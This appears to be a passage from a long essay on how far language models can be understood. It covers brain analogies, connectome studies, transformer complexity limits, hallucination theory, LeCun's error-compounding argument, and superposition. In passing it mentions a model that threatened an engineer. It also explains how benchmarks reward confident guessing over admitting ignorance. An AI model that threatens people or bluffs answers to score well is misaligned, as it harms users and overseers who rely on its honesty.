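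Unlike a brain, this chip has an explanation that electrical engineering students learn. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds numbers. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors".

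Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needs during start-up and another does not. Researchers who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that they had found a Donkey Kong transistor.

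The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, just as some neurons respond to brightness, but none of the five transistors given as examples had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Averages over regions of the chip showed rhythms that looked like brain waves but had no function. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator (a store for results), but for one of the games it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals are part of how the chip works, but they don't explain how it processes an instruction.

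Complete data were still useful in the study, since the map of the wiring made the simulation possible. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game. They also warn against generalizing from a chip to a brain, since a small team designed the 6502 over a few years and brains evolved. But the defender replied that people fail to understand brains because they lack data. In this study the data were complete and a good explanation existed, yet standard methods did not reveal it.

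The result is also a warning to people who study language models. A neuron that seems to stand for "Donkey Kong" may do something more basic, even if deleting it stops the model from writing about Donkey Kong. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence for their account of how a model does modular addition, because the account made exact predictions.

### The worm and the fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a popular example in this debate because its nervous system has only 302 neurons. Henry is nearly right that people have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the original map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly.

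In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how well the wiring predicts what the neurons do. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a beam of light and glow when active, stimulated one neuron at a time, and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head.

They compared the responses with those of a computer model based on the wiring. Pairs for which the model predicted a strong response did tend to respond more strongly. But overall, its predictions of response size were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. When the researchers adjusted the model's connection strengths to fit their measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor.

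One reason is that neurons also release substances that drift to other neurons without any direct connection, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signaling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. So the worm's wiring diagram is an incomplete low-level description, more like the design of a language model without its weights, and it supports the brain comparison less well than people often suppose. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behavior "unresolved", but notes that some features of the wiring do predict function, particularly in the circuits for movement.

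Studies of fruit flies have had more success. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers didn't know how strong each type of connection is or how quickly each type of neuron responds. Neurons of the same type share these values, so there were only 734 unknown numbers. The researchers set them by gradient descent, training the network to detect motion in videos without using recordings of real neurons.

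They trained 50 such networks and examined the ten that performed best. They showed these networks flashes and moving edges and compared the responses with published measurements from 26 studies of real flies. Some neurons in a fly respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 types of neuron for which biologists knew it. The networks also correctly predicted which neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well but did poorly on direction. Networks that were trained on the task but had only a rough version of the wiring did poorly overall.

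Other researchers have used the fly's wiring without training a network on a task. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a simple simulation of the central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The simulation predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs in order to extend its proboscis (feeding tube) toward it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the wiring that six types of neuron help the fly see shapes, and left others to test this prediction.

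These results help the defender's case. Lappalainen and colleagues started from a structure and a task, which resemble the operations and the objective in the reductive rebuttal, and learned a lot about individual neurons. But the fly's wiring evolved and already contains much of the solution. In a standard transformer, each weight matrix connects every input number to every output number, so the design gives few clues about what any connection will do. Lappalainen and colleagues report that their method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others. They also had only 734 numbers to find, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and they still had to run experiments on their trained networks to find out what the neurons did.

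### What researchers can do with a model

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, published two years before the first transformer, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked whether people would understand a brain circuit if they could measure every connection and signal in it. They noted that this information was already available for artificial neural networks. Researchers know every connection in such a network, the activity of every neuron, the network's learning rule and all its training data. "Yet a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us," they wrote.

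Gao and Ganguli borrowed a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman: people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how water will flow through a pipe before running a simulation. If simulating a circuit were the only way to predict what it does, Gao and Ganguli would hesitate to call it understood. The clock algorithm passes this test for modular addition, and the account of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku passes it for one small skill.

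In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) came to a similar conclusion. They had complete descriptions of networks that recognize images or play Go, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how these networks choose a label or a move. They also thought such a network must be far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers can run any experiment they like on the network.

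Researchers can record far more of a model's activity than of a brain's. Henry met a neuroscientist at the university event where he heard the "black box" quiz. The neuroscientist records the brain's electrical activity through 64 channels while people read sentences, some of which contain a grammatical error. The errors produced a characteristic signal, but only when the experiment included questions about the text. Anyone with GPT-3's weights could record 1.2 million activations for each token of any sentence, as often as they liked.

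| | Human brain | *C. elegans* | Language model, for someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record all the parts at once | No | Nearly all neurons in the head, indirectly | Every activation |
| Make an exact copy | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment under identical conditions | No | No, responses vary between trials and worms | Yes, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Change a single part | Hardly ever | Yes, with limits | Any weight or activation |
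| Know how it came to be as it is | In outline | In outline | The full recipe, for the developers |

This makes the phrase "opaque like a brain" misleading. Much about brains is unknown because researchers can't measure it. In 2015, Gao and Ganguli calculated that, at the rate of progress at the time, it would take more than a century before researchers could record all the neurons in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behavior. Someone studying a language model can test an idea the same afternoon, without waiting for better instruments.

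Researchers with access to a network's internals still need ideas about how to explain it, though. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that researchers who fail to explain a brain recording can always blame something they didn't record, such as a signal from another region. They can't do this with an artificial network, but they can still fail to explain it. She also warns that people can easily find stories that seem to explain a complex system. She recommends using each explanation to predict the result of a new experiment and then running the experiment, which is much quicker on a network than on an animal. After their first idea about line breaks failed, Gurnee and colleagues tested their later account this way.

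### Is a network like a gas?

A liter of air contains about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, and nobody knows where they all are. Engineers still understand air well enough to build pumps and engines, because a few quantities summarize what the molecules do. For example, halving a gas's volume at the same temperature doubles its pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing. A defender of the rebuttal could argue that people can likewise understand language models without knowing what the individual weights do. Altman suggests something similar when he remarks that there are other ways to understand a person than neuron by neuron.

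Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain in the way a gas can be summarized, but Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails for complicated abilities. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, and the gas soon loses all trace of how it got into its container. In a brain, each cell may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as birth.

Their reasons apply to trained networks as well. If two molecules exchanged speeds, the temperature of the gas would stay the same, because temperature depends only on the average energy of the molecules. In the small model with ten weights, the first row of the first matrix is (1, −2), and the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.665 for the question about the hot dog. Swapping these two weights leaves the average of the weights unchanged, but the row becomes (−2, 1), and the first result for the vector (3, 1) changes from 1 to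 −5. ReLU then sets both results to zero, so all three scores are zero and each token gets a probability of one third.

The weights of a real model also retain information for a long time, since the model may be able to recite a passage after training on trillions more tokens.

In many neuroscience experiments, a few patterns account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli suspect that this simplicity often comes more from the experiment than from the brain. They showed mathematically that a simple task limits how many patterns can appear, no matter how many neurons are recorded, and confirmed this in monkeys that only had to reach in one of eight directions. The modular addition model may likewise have a neat description, with five circles, partly because its task is so simple. Lillicrap and Kording expect no equally compact description of a system that knows a great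 deal about a complicated world, although they admit that people have often achieved things that seemed impossible.

Language models have some quantities that resemble temperature. The average loss, for example, is useful for comparing models or noticing that training has gone wrong. But people who call models opaque usually want to know something more specific, such as why a model chose a certain word or threatened an engineer. The temperature of a room doesn't explain the path of one molecule either, but people rarely care about that path, whereas many care about a single answer from a chatbot.

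### What the comparison leaves out about minds

People can know what the parts of a language model or a brain do without knowing how the whole works. The same is true of a superconductor or the chip in an old games console, so the comparison with the brain does not imply that a language model has something like a mind.

Putnam thought people feared that science would "debunk" them by explaining their behavior mechanically, and he used the peg example to argue that mental life is real and autonomous whatever it is made of. Murphy objects that this doesn't follow, because the particles in someone's brain could determine their thoughts even if we can't deduce those thoughts from the particles. Even if Putnam was right about people, his argument starts from the fact that they have minds, which would first have to be shown for a language model.

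Researchers who study artificial networks to learn about brains are cautious here too. Gao and Ganguli did not believe that understanding these networks would directly reveal how the far more complex biological ones work. Lindsay notes that artificial networks and brains share some basic features, such as units that add up weighted inputs, and that some image-recognition networks predict the activity of real neurons in the visual system. But she wants to test neuroscience's tools on artificial networks whether or not they work like brains, and she thinks a good tool might show that they don't.

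## What can be predicted from the recipe alone?

Anyone who knows a model's recipe (its architecture, objective, learning rule and training data) can predict several things about how the trained model will behave without looking at its weights. These predictions are the best argument for the reductive rebuttal. Some have held up well, but one of the best known has not. It says that long answers must fail because errors accumulate.

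### Letters that the model never receives

The simplest prediction is that questions about a word's letters should be unusually hard for a model, although they are trivial for a person who sees the letters. The model's input consists of token numbers, which don't reveal spelling. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model can answer a question about letters only if it has learned the spelling of each token from its training text.

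In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but a model may receive the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 or 7.

Tokens make letters harder for language models to use, but they don't make counting letters impossible. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and the models spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of them correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, counted the Ds correctly by first spelling the word letter by letter.

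Numbers have a similar problem. GPT-3's tokenizer treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into 9 and 41. Millière and Buckner think this uneven splitting explains much of why models struggle with longer sums. The splitting can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit additions wrong even though each number is a single token.

### What a model can remember

A model's weights stay the same while people use it, and each new token depends only on the weights, the text so far and a random draw. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, describes the model as a function from past tokens to probabilities, with no hidden "mind state" carried from one step to the next. Activations from earlier positions influence later ones, as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. But the same text always produces the same activations (apart from rounding),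 so they add no information beyond the text and the weights.

So a model can remember something in only three ways: in its weights, in its context (the text it is currently processing), or in an external store that software copies back into the context. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number without writing it down and to reveal it three messages later. The conversation doesn't contain the number. If we run the last step several times with different random draws, the chatbot may reveal several different numbers, none of which was chosen in advance. If the software lets the model write private notes and keeps them in the context, the number can stay the same.

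The context also has a maximum length. Attention compares each position with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. Software has to shorten a text that exceeds the limit or process it in pieces. If the software removes the part containing a user's name, and the name isn't stored anywhere else, the model can only guess it. This prediction is about as certain as any prediction about a language model can be. But we can't predict from the length limit how well the model will use the text it still has.

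### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has the same number of layers for every question. A longer text adds work within each layer but no sequential steps. This limits which problems a model can solve if it has to answer immediately.

Computer scientists describe the limit with circuits made of simple gates, which receive and produce zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Longer inputs need larger circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve under two conditions, set out in *Let Me Think!* (2025). The circuit's width may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, and its depth must stay below a fixed limit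 however long the input is. The circuit can therefore apply many gates at once, but only a limited number in sequence.

Several groups have proved that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results agree. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the proof to transformers that calculate with far more digits than is practical.

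A shell game with five cups is an example of what this excludes. A ball is under one of the cups, and the input is a long list of swaps. The effect of each swap on the ball depends on where the ball was before. Most computer scientists believe that no family of fixed-depth circuits can find the ball for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. A person can easily find the ball by noting its position after each swap. A language model can do the same if it writes the positions down, because each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

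In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this writing helps. The table gives the number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Written steps for n tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more, with no known problem that benefits |
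| About n | 1,000 | Any task like the shell game, with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | 1 million | Whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing out steps, solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems get larger.

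Tests of real models fit the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems that the theory had inspired. But the theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. A model with 96 layers might solve every shell game with 20 swaps, and the theorems don't give the number of swaps at which it starts to fail. The positive results also use a slightly idealized transformer, and they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. And people knew from experience that models reason better when they write out their steps before Merrill and Sabharwal set out to explain why.

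### Probable answers come more easily

Predictions can also come from the objective. Gyges argues informally that a good model must have some way of representing people's traits, because a model that learns from an argument between Alice and Bob has to predict that each will go on talking in character. McCoy and colleagues reasoned similarly but derived something they could measure. They compare their method to explaining an animal by the problems it had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has to find them again, does better on spatial memory tests than a related jay that relies less on hidden food.

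Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each encoded message has only one correct decoding, whether or not the decoded sentence sounds natural.

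The derivation uses Bayes' rule, according to which the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to a product:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the encoded message fits the answer, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would make no difference. If the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, the message might fit the correct sentence nine times as well as one wrong sentence. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one then gets a probability of 90%. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, the odds are 9 to 20, and the correct one gets 31%.

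To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words to create even less likely text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. In one altered sentence, "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users," GPT-4 turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

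They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse order, which web pages mention far less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, the figures were 82% and 80%. This is good evidence that frequency matters and that sorting backward is not simply harder. The result for a shift of 13 (rot-13) fits less well, because it is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

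McCoy and colleagues were wise to claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. A year later they tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in written steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely ones. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 could form a word from the second letters of a list of words only 3% of the time, while o1 could do it 99.9% of the time.

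Even so, o1 wrote far more tokens for second letters than for first letters. And when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", alphabetical order was again easier than reverse order. Before testing o1, they had reason to think that reinforcement learning might remove the effect, and also that the earlier training on text might preserve it. Both expectations were partly right, but nobody could have calculated the sizes of the two influences from the recipe.

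### Why models invent birthdays

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors like this follow from the training objective, even if every statement in the training data is true.

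The argument assumes that a base model with a low loss is calibrated, which means that its probabilities roughly match real frequencies. It also assumes that the training data contain many arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once.

Suppose a text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give a singer's, and two give the birthdays of two different private people. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, give a fact that appears only once. Alan Turing found that in a large sample (ten statements are too few), this share is a good estimate of how often the next statement will contain a fact that hasn't appeared yet. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthday statements that aren't in its training text. Since no pattern connects a person's name with a date, the model has no basis for favoring the true date over the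 364 false ones, and nearly all of this 20% goes to false statements. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

They derive this from a more general result. We can use any language model to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If we test this judge on a mixture of half true and half false statements, then

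error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − corrections

The corrections are small if the model is calibrated and there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For birthdays that the model has never seen, the judge does no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time. Twice one half is 1, so the model is wrong almost every time it writes such a birthday.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). To test it, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on facts about films and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory also implies that a model can state fewer falsehoods if it is badly calibrated. When Miao and Kearns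 repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, the models became overconfident about facts they had seen, which reduced false statements by up to 40%. They also got significant reductions in six of eight setups with fine-tuned transformers.

The lower bound applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can change the calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Other researchers have proved that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations "can be made statistically negligible".

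Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain after post-training to the way developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. This is a plausible account of the incentives, though it doesn't show how much each benchmark contributed.

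Kalai and colleagues stress that the argument would apply equally to a model that produced whole documents at once instead of one token at a time, as long as training fitted it to the distribution of real text. The description "just next-token prediction" isn't enough to derive the result, because one also has to know how often facts are repeated in the training data, which many developers don't publish.

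### Forecasting the loss

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. Researchers fit them to the results of small training runs. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage. If the first increase lowers that part from 1.0 to 0.8, the formula predicts 0.64 after the second and 0.51 after the third.

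These forecasts can be very accurate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted GPT-4's performance on some programming problems, but it acknowledged that other abilities were still hard to predict. One test asked models to judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

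The loss is easier to forecast because it averages over all kinds of text, so a model could gain or lose a rare skill without visibly changing the loss curve. Scaling laws also support the reductive rebuttal less than the other predictions do, because developers can't work out the numbers in them from the recipe alone. Developers can use these laws without looking inside a model, but they first have to train a series of smaller models and measure the results.

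### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a prediction that would be far more important if it were true. He argued that "autoregressive" language models, which produce each token from the ones before it, are doomed. His posts on the subject, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, define e as the probability that a token takes the text outside the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

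(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. For 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability halves roughly every 70 tokens. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e but not that it could solve the problem. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he also wrote in his slides that these models "cannot be made factual" and are not controllable.

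Models now complete tasks that need far more than 1,000 tokens. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task length at which this model succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives a 50% chance of success only if e is about 0.000007, or one fatal error in 144,000 tokens.

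The formula could still be right if e really has become that small, but it would then predict only that doubling an answer's length squares its chance of success, not that long answers fail. Whether 100 tokens or 100,000 are too many depends on e, which nobody can derive from the recipe.

Even this prediction depends on the assumption that errors are independent, so that the risk of error at each token is the same whatever the model has already written. In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether the process might correct itself, and LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

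One objection is that some tokens are more likely to be wrong than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes a few key tokens, where an answer can go wrong, from the many that grammar and context practically determine. If 10 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the others have almost none, the whole answer is correct about 90% of the time.

Models can also correct their own mistakes. Miranda suggests an alternative in which a model switches between being on track and off track. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning. In the long run it is on track 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, however much longer the text gets. Recovery is especially likely if a separate program checks each step and makes the model try again. Miranda presents this alternative as a hypothesis to test against real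 success rates.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still argues that quality declines as errors accumulate, but it assumes that later tokens never correct an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a task such as copying a password, where one wrong character spoils the result, but less so for a proof or a program, which a model can revise before giving its final answer.

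If errors aren't independent, a model could also do worse on long answers than LeCun's formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches, without measured values, how errors that remain in the context could make further errors more likely. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two models predicted the last digit of a result better after the correct earlier digits than after digits they had generated themselves. One suggested explanation is that a model that has begun a wrong answer continues to get it wrong. So a model may correct its errors or add to them, and knowing that it writes one token at a time doesn't tell us which will happen.

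LeCun hasn't changed his mind about language models. Brown University (2026) reports that in an April talk he called counting on them to reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He argued that AI systems need to learn from video, sound and scientific data as well as text. That argument is separate from the formula and could be right even though the formula predicted long answers poorly.

### Where the premises come from

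The successful predictions rest on facts that people can look up or count. Developers choose the tokenizer, the number of layers and the length of the context. Anyone with the training data can count how often a birthday or a cipher appears in it. LeCun also started from a fact about the design, that the model writes one token after another, but he needed assumptions about how often a model makes a fatal error and whether one error affects the next. Both depend on the learned algorithm and can change with further training. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a model for finding its own mistakes before it gives an answer. Emergent misalignment was also hard to foresee because it depended on how a model would extend what it had learned to unrelated questions.

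The successful predictions are also more modest claims that one task is harder than another, that an error rate has a lower limit, or that a problem needs written steps. Some came after the fact. For example, users had complained about hallucinations long before Kalai and colleagues explained them. Better evidence comes from results that researchers derived before observing them, such as the effect of unlikely sentences on GPT-4's decoding and the benefit of repeating a few training examples.

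This is knowledge about language models, and people who say that *nothing* is understood about them overlook it. But the recipe helps with only part of what people want to know. McCoy and colleagues could predict that GPT-4 would decode strange sentences less accurately than ordinary ones. They note that they used Bayes' rule to describe the problem a model has to solve, and that the model itself may not calculate anything like it. Their prediction would have been the same whether GPT-4 shifted letters one by one or recognized whole encoded words it had seen before.

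## Is there more to understand than the recipe, and how much has been found?

A defender of the reductive rebuttal can admit that the recipe does not reveal the learned algorithm and still deny that people are missing anything. A phone book is too long to memorize, but anyone who knows how the publisher collects and sorts the numbers understands it. Perhaps the recipe is likewise all there is to understand about a language model, and the weights are only a very long list.

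### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Lillicrap and Kording make much of the same argument, though not to defend the rebuttal. They teach their students the code that trains a network to recognize images or play Go. It fills a few computer screens, and the students understand it. Training then produces millions of weights that neither the students nor their teachers can explain. They write that, for now, people understand neural networks best through how the networks develop and learn.

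Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by compressibility, which is how short a description can get and still do its job. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and nobody knows a short way to judge a position. Knowledge that eliminated half of these games would be practically useless, because the number left would still have about 10⁴⁸ digits. They think that unbeatable play at Go takes a huge number of rules, and that after learning any small set of them a player would still have a lot to gain from the others. People have long tried to condense the game into instruction books, mostly without success.

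A network that recognizes objects or writes text has to learn about a world that is at least as irregular as Go. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so no rule can replace them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects. Attempts to shrink networks are consistent with this. In 2019, researchers could not easily shrink a network that classifies photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the small versions.

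This is a good argument that any complete account of what a model *knows* must be long. It is a weaker argument that an account of how the model uses that knowledge must also be long, because the second doesn't follow from the first. Nobody can shorten the numbers in a phone book, for example, but one sentence is enough to explain how to find them, since the names are in alphabetical order. Nobody chose how a language model finds a birthday among its weights, as a publisher chose alphabetical order, but the explanation may still be short even if the model stores a million birthdays. Judging a Go position could be different, because the knowledge and its use may be the same thing. Nobody knows how much of what a language model does is like looking up a number and how much is like judging a position.

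Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't support the rebuttal's conclusion. If a trained network has no short description, then people don't know how it chooses its moves and never will. Lillicrap and Kording call people's understanding of trained networks "massively more shallow" than their understanding of the code, and write that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of AlphaGo, which plays Go, or of GPT-2. They leave open whether people will find a good description, prove that none exists, or learn that only some superhuman intelligence could grasp it. One sign of success would be an "intermediate language" in which people could write a strong Go network directly instead of training it. Tracr, the compiler that turns readable programs into weights, does this for counting letters and sorting short lists, which are much simpler tasks than playing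 Go.

Lindsay quotes their pessimism but is more hopeful. She grants that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of every trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect *some* description that is shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. She also asks why anyone who considers artificial networks beyond understanding would expect to do better with the brain. Even if she is right about shorter descriptions, they might not help much. A description of GPT-3 a thousand times shorter than its weights would still have 175 million entries.

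### A node for "wet nose"

In Communications of the ACM, Hill argues that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided for a different reason. Her objection is that researchers expect the wrong words in the description, not that it would be too long. People in Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm. Everyone would be astonished to find nodes for these four in a network, she argues, and she sees no more reason to expect one for "wet nose". People may not even know which features they use themselves. Someone who claims to recognize dogs by their fur might instead rely on their gait or the tilt of the head.

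She gives a good reason to distrust the first label that comes to mind, but a weaker reason to stop looking. A network could use a feature that has no name but that people can describe once they notice it. For example, the clock algorithm adds numbers by multiplying cosines, which no person does, but it can be described in a page.

Hill's example also comes from images. For language, she is not surprised that the vector for "queen" lies close to a combination of the vectors for "king", "male" and "female", because the vectors come from text that people wrote. By the same reasoning, a model that learns from human writing should contain many human concepts.

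### Five concepts in two neurons

Interpretability researchers began by looking for single neurons with recognizable meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that they found some in image-recognition networks, but that a network's representations don't always correspond to its individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

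For years, the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts. If the two neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point, the five concepts can be directions from the center, 72 degrees apart, with "dog" at 0 degrees, for example, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. To check whether a concept is present, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's coordinates and adds the products. When only one concept is present, the result is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction being checked.

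| Concept | Score when only "dog" is present | Score when "dog" and "heart" are present |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (0°) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple (72°) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart (144°) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Fourth concept (216°) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Fifth concept (288°) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

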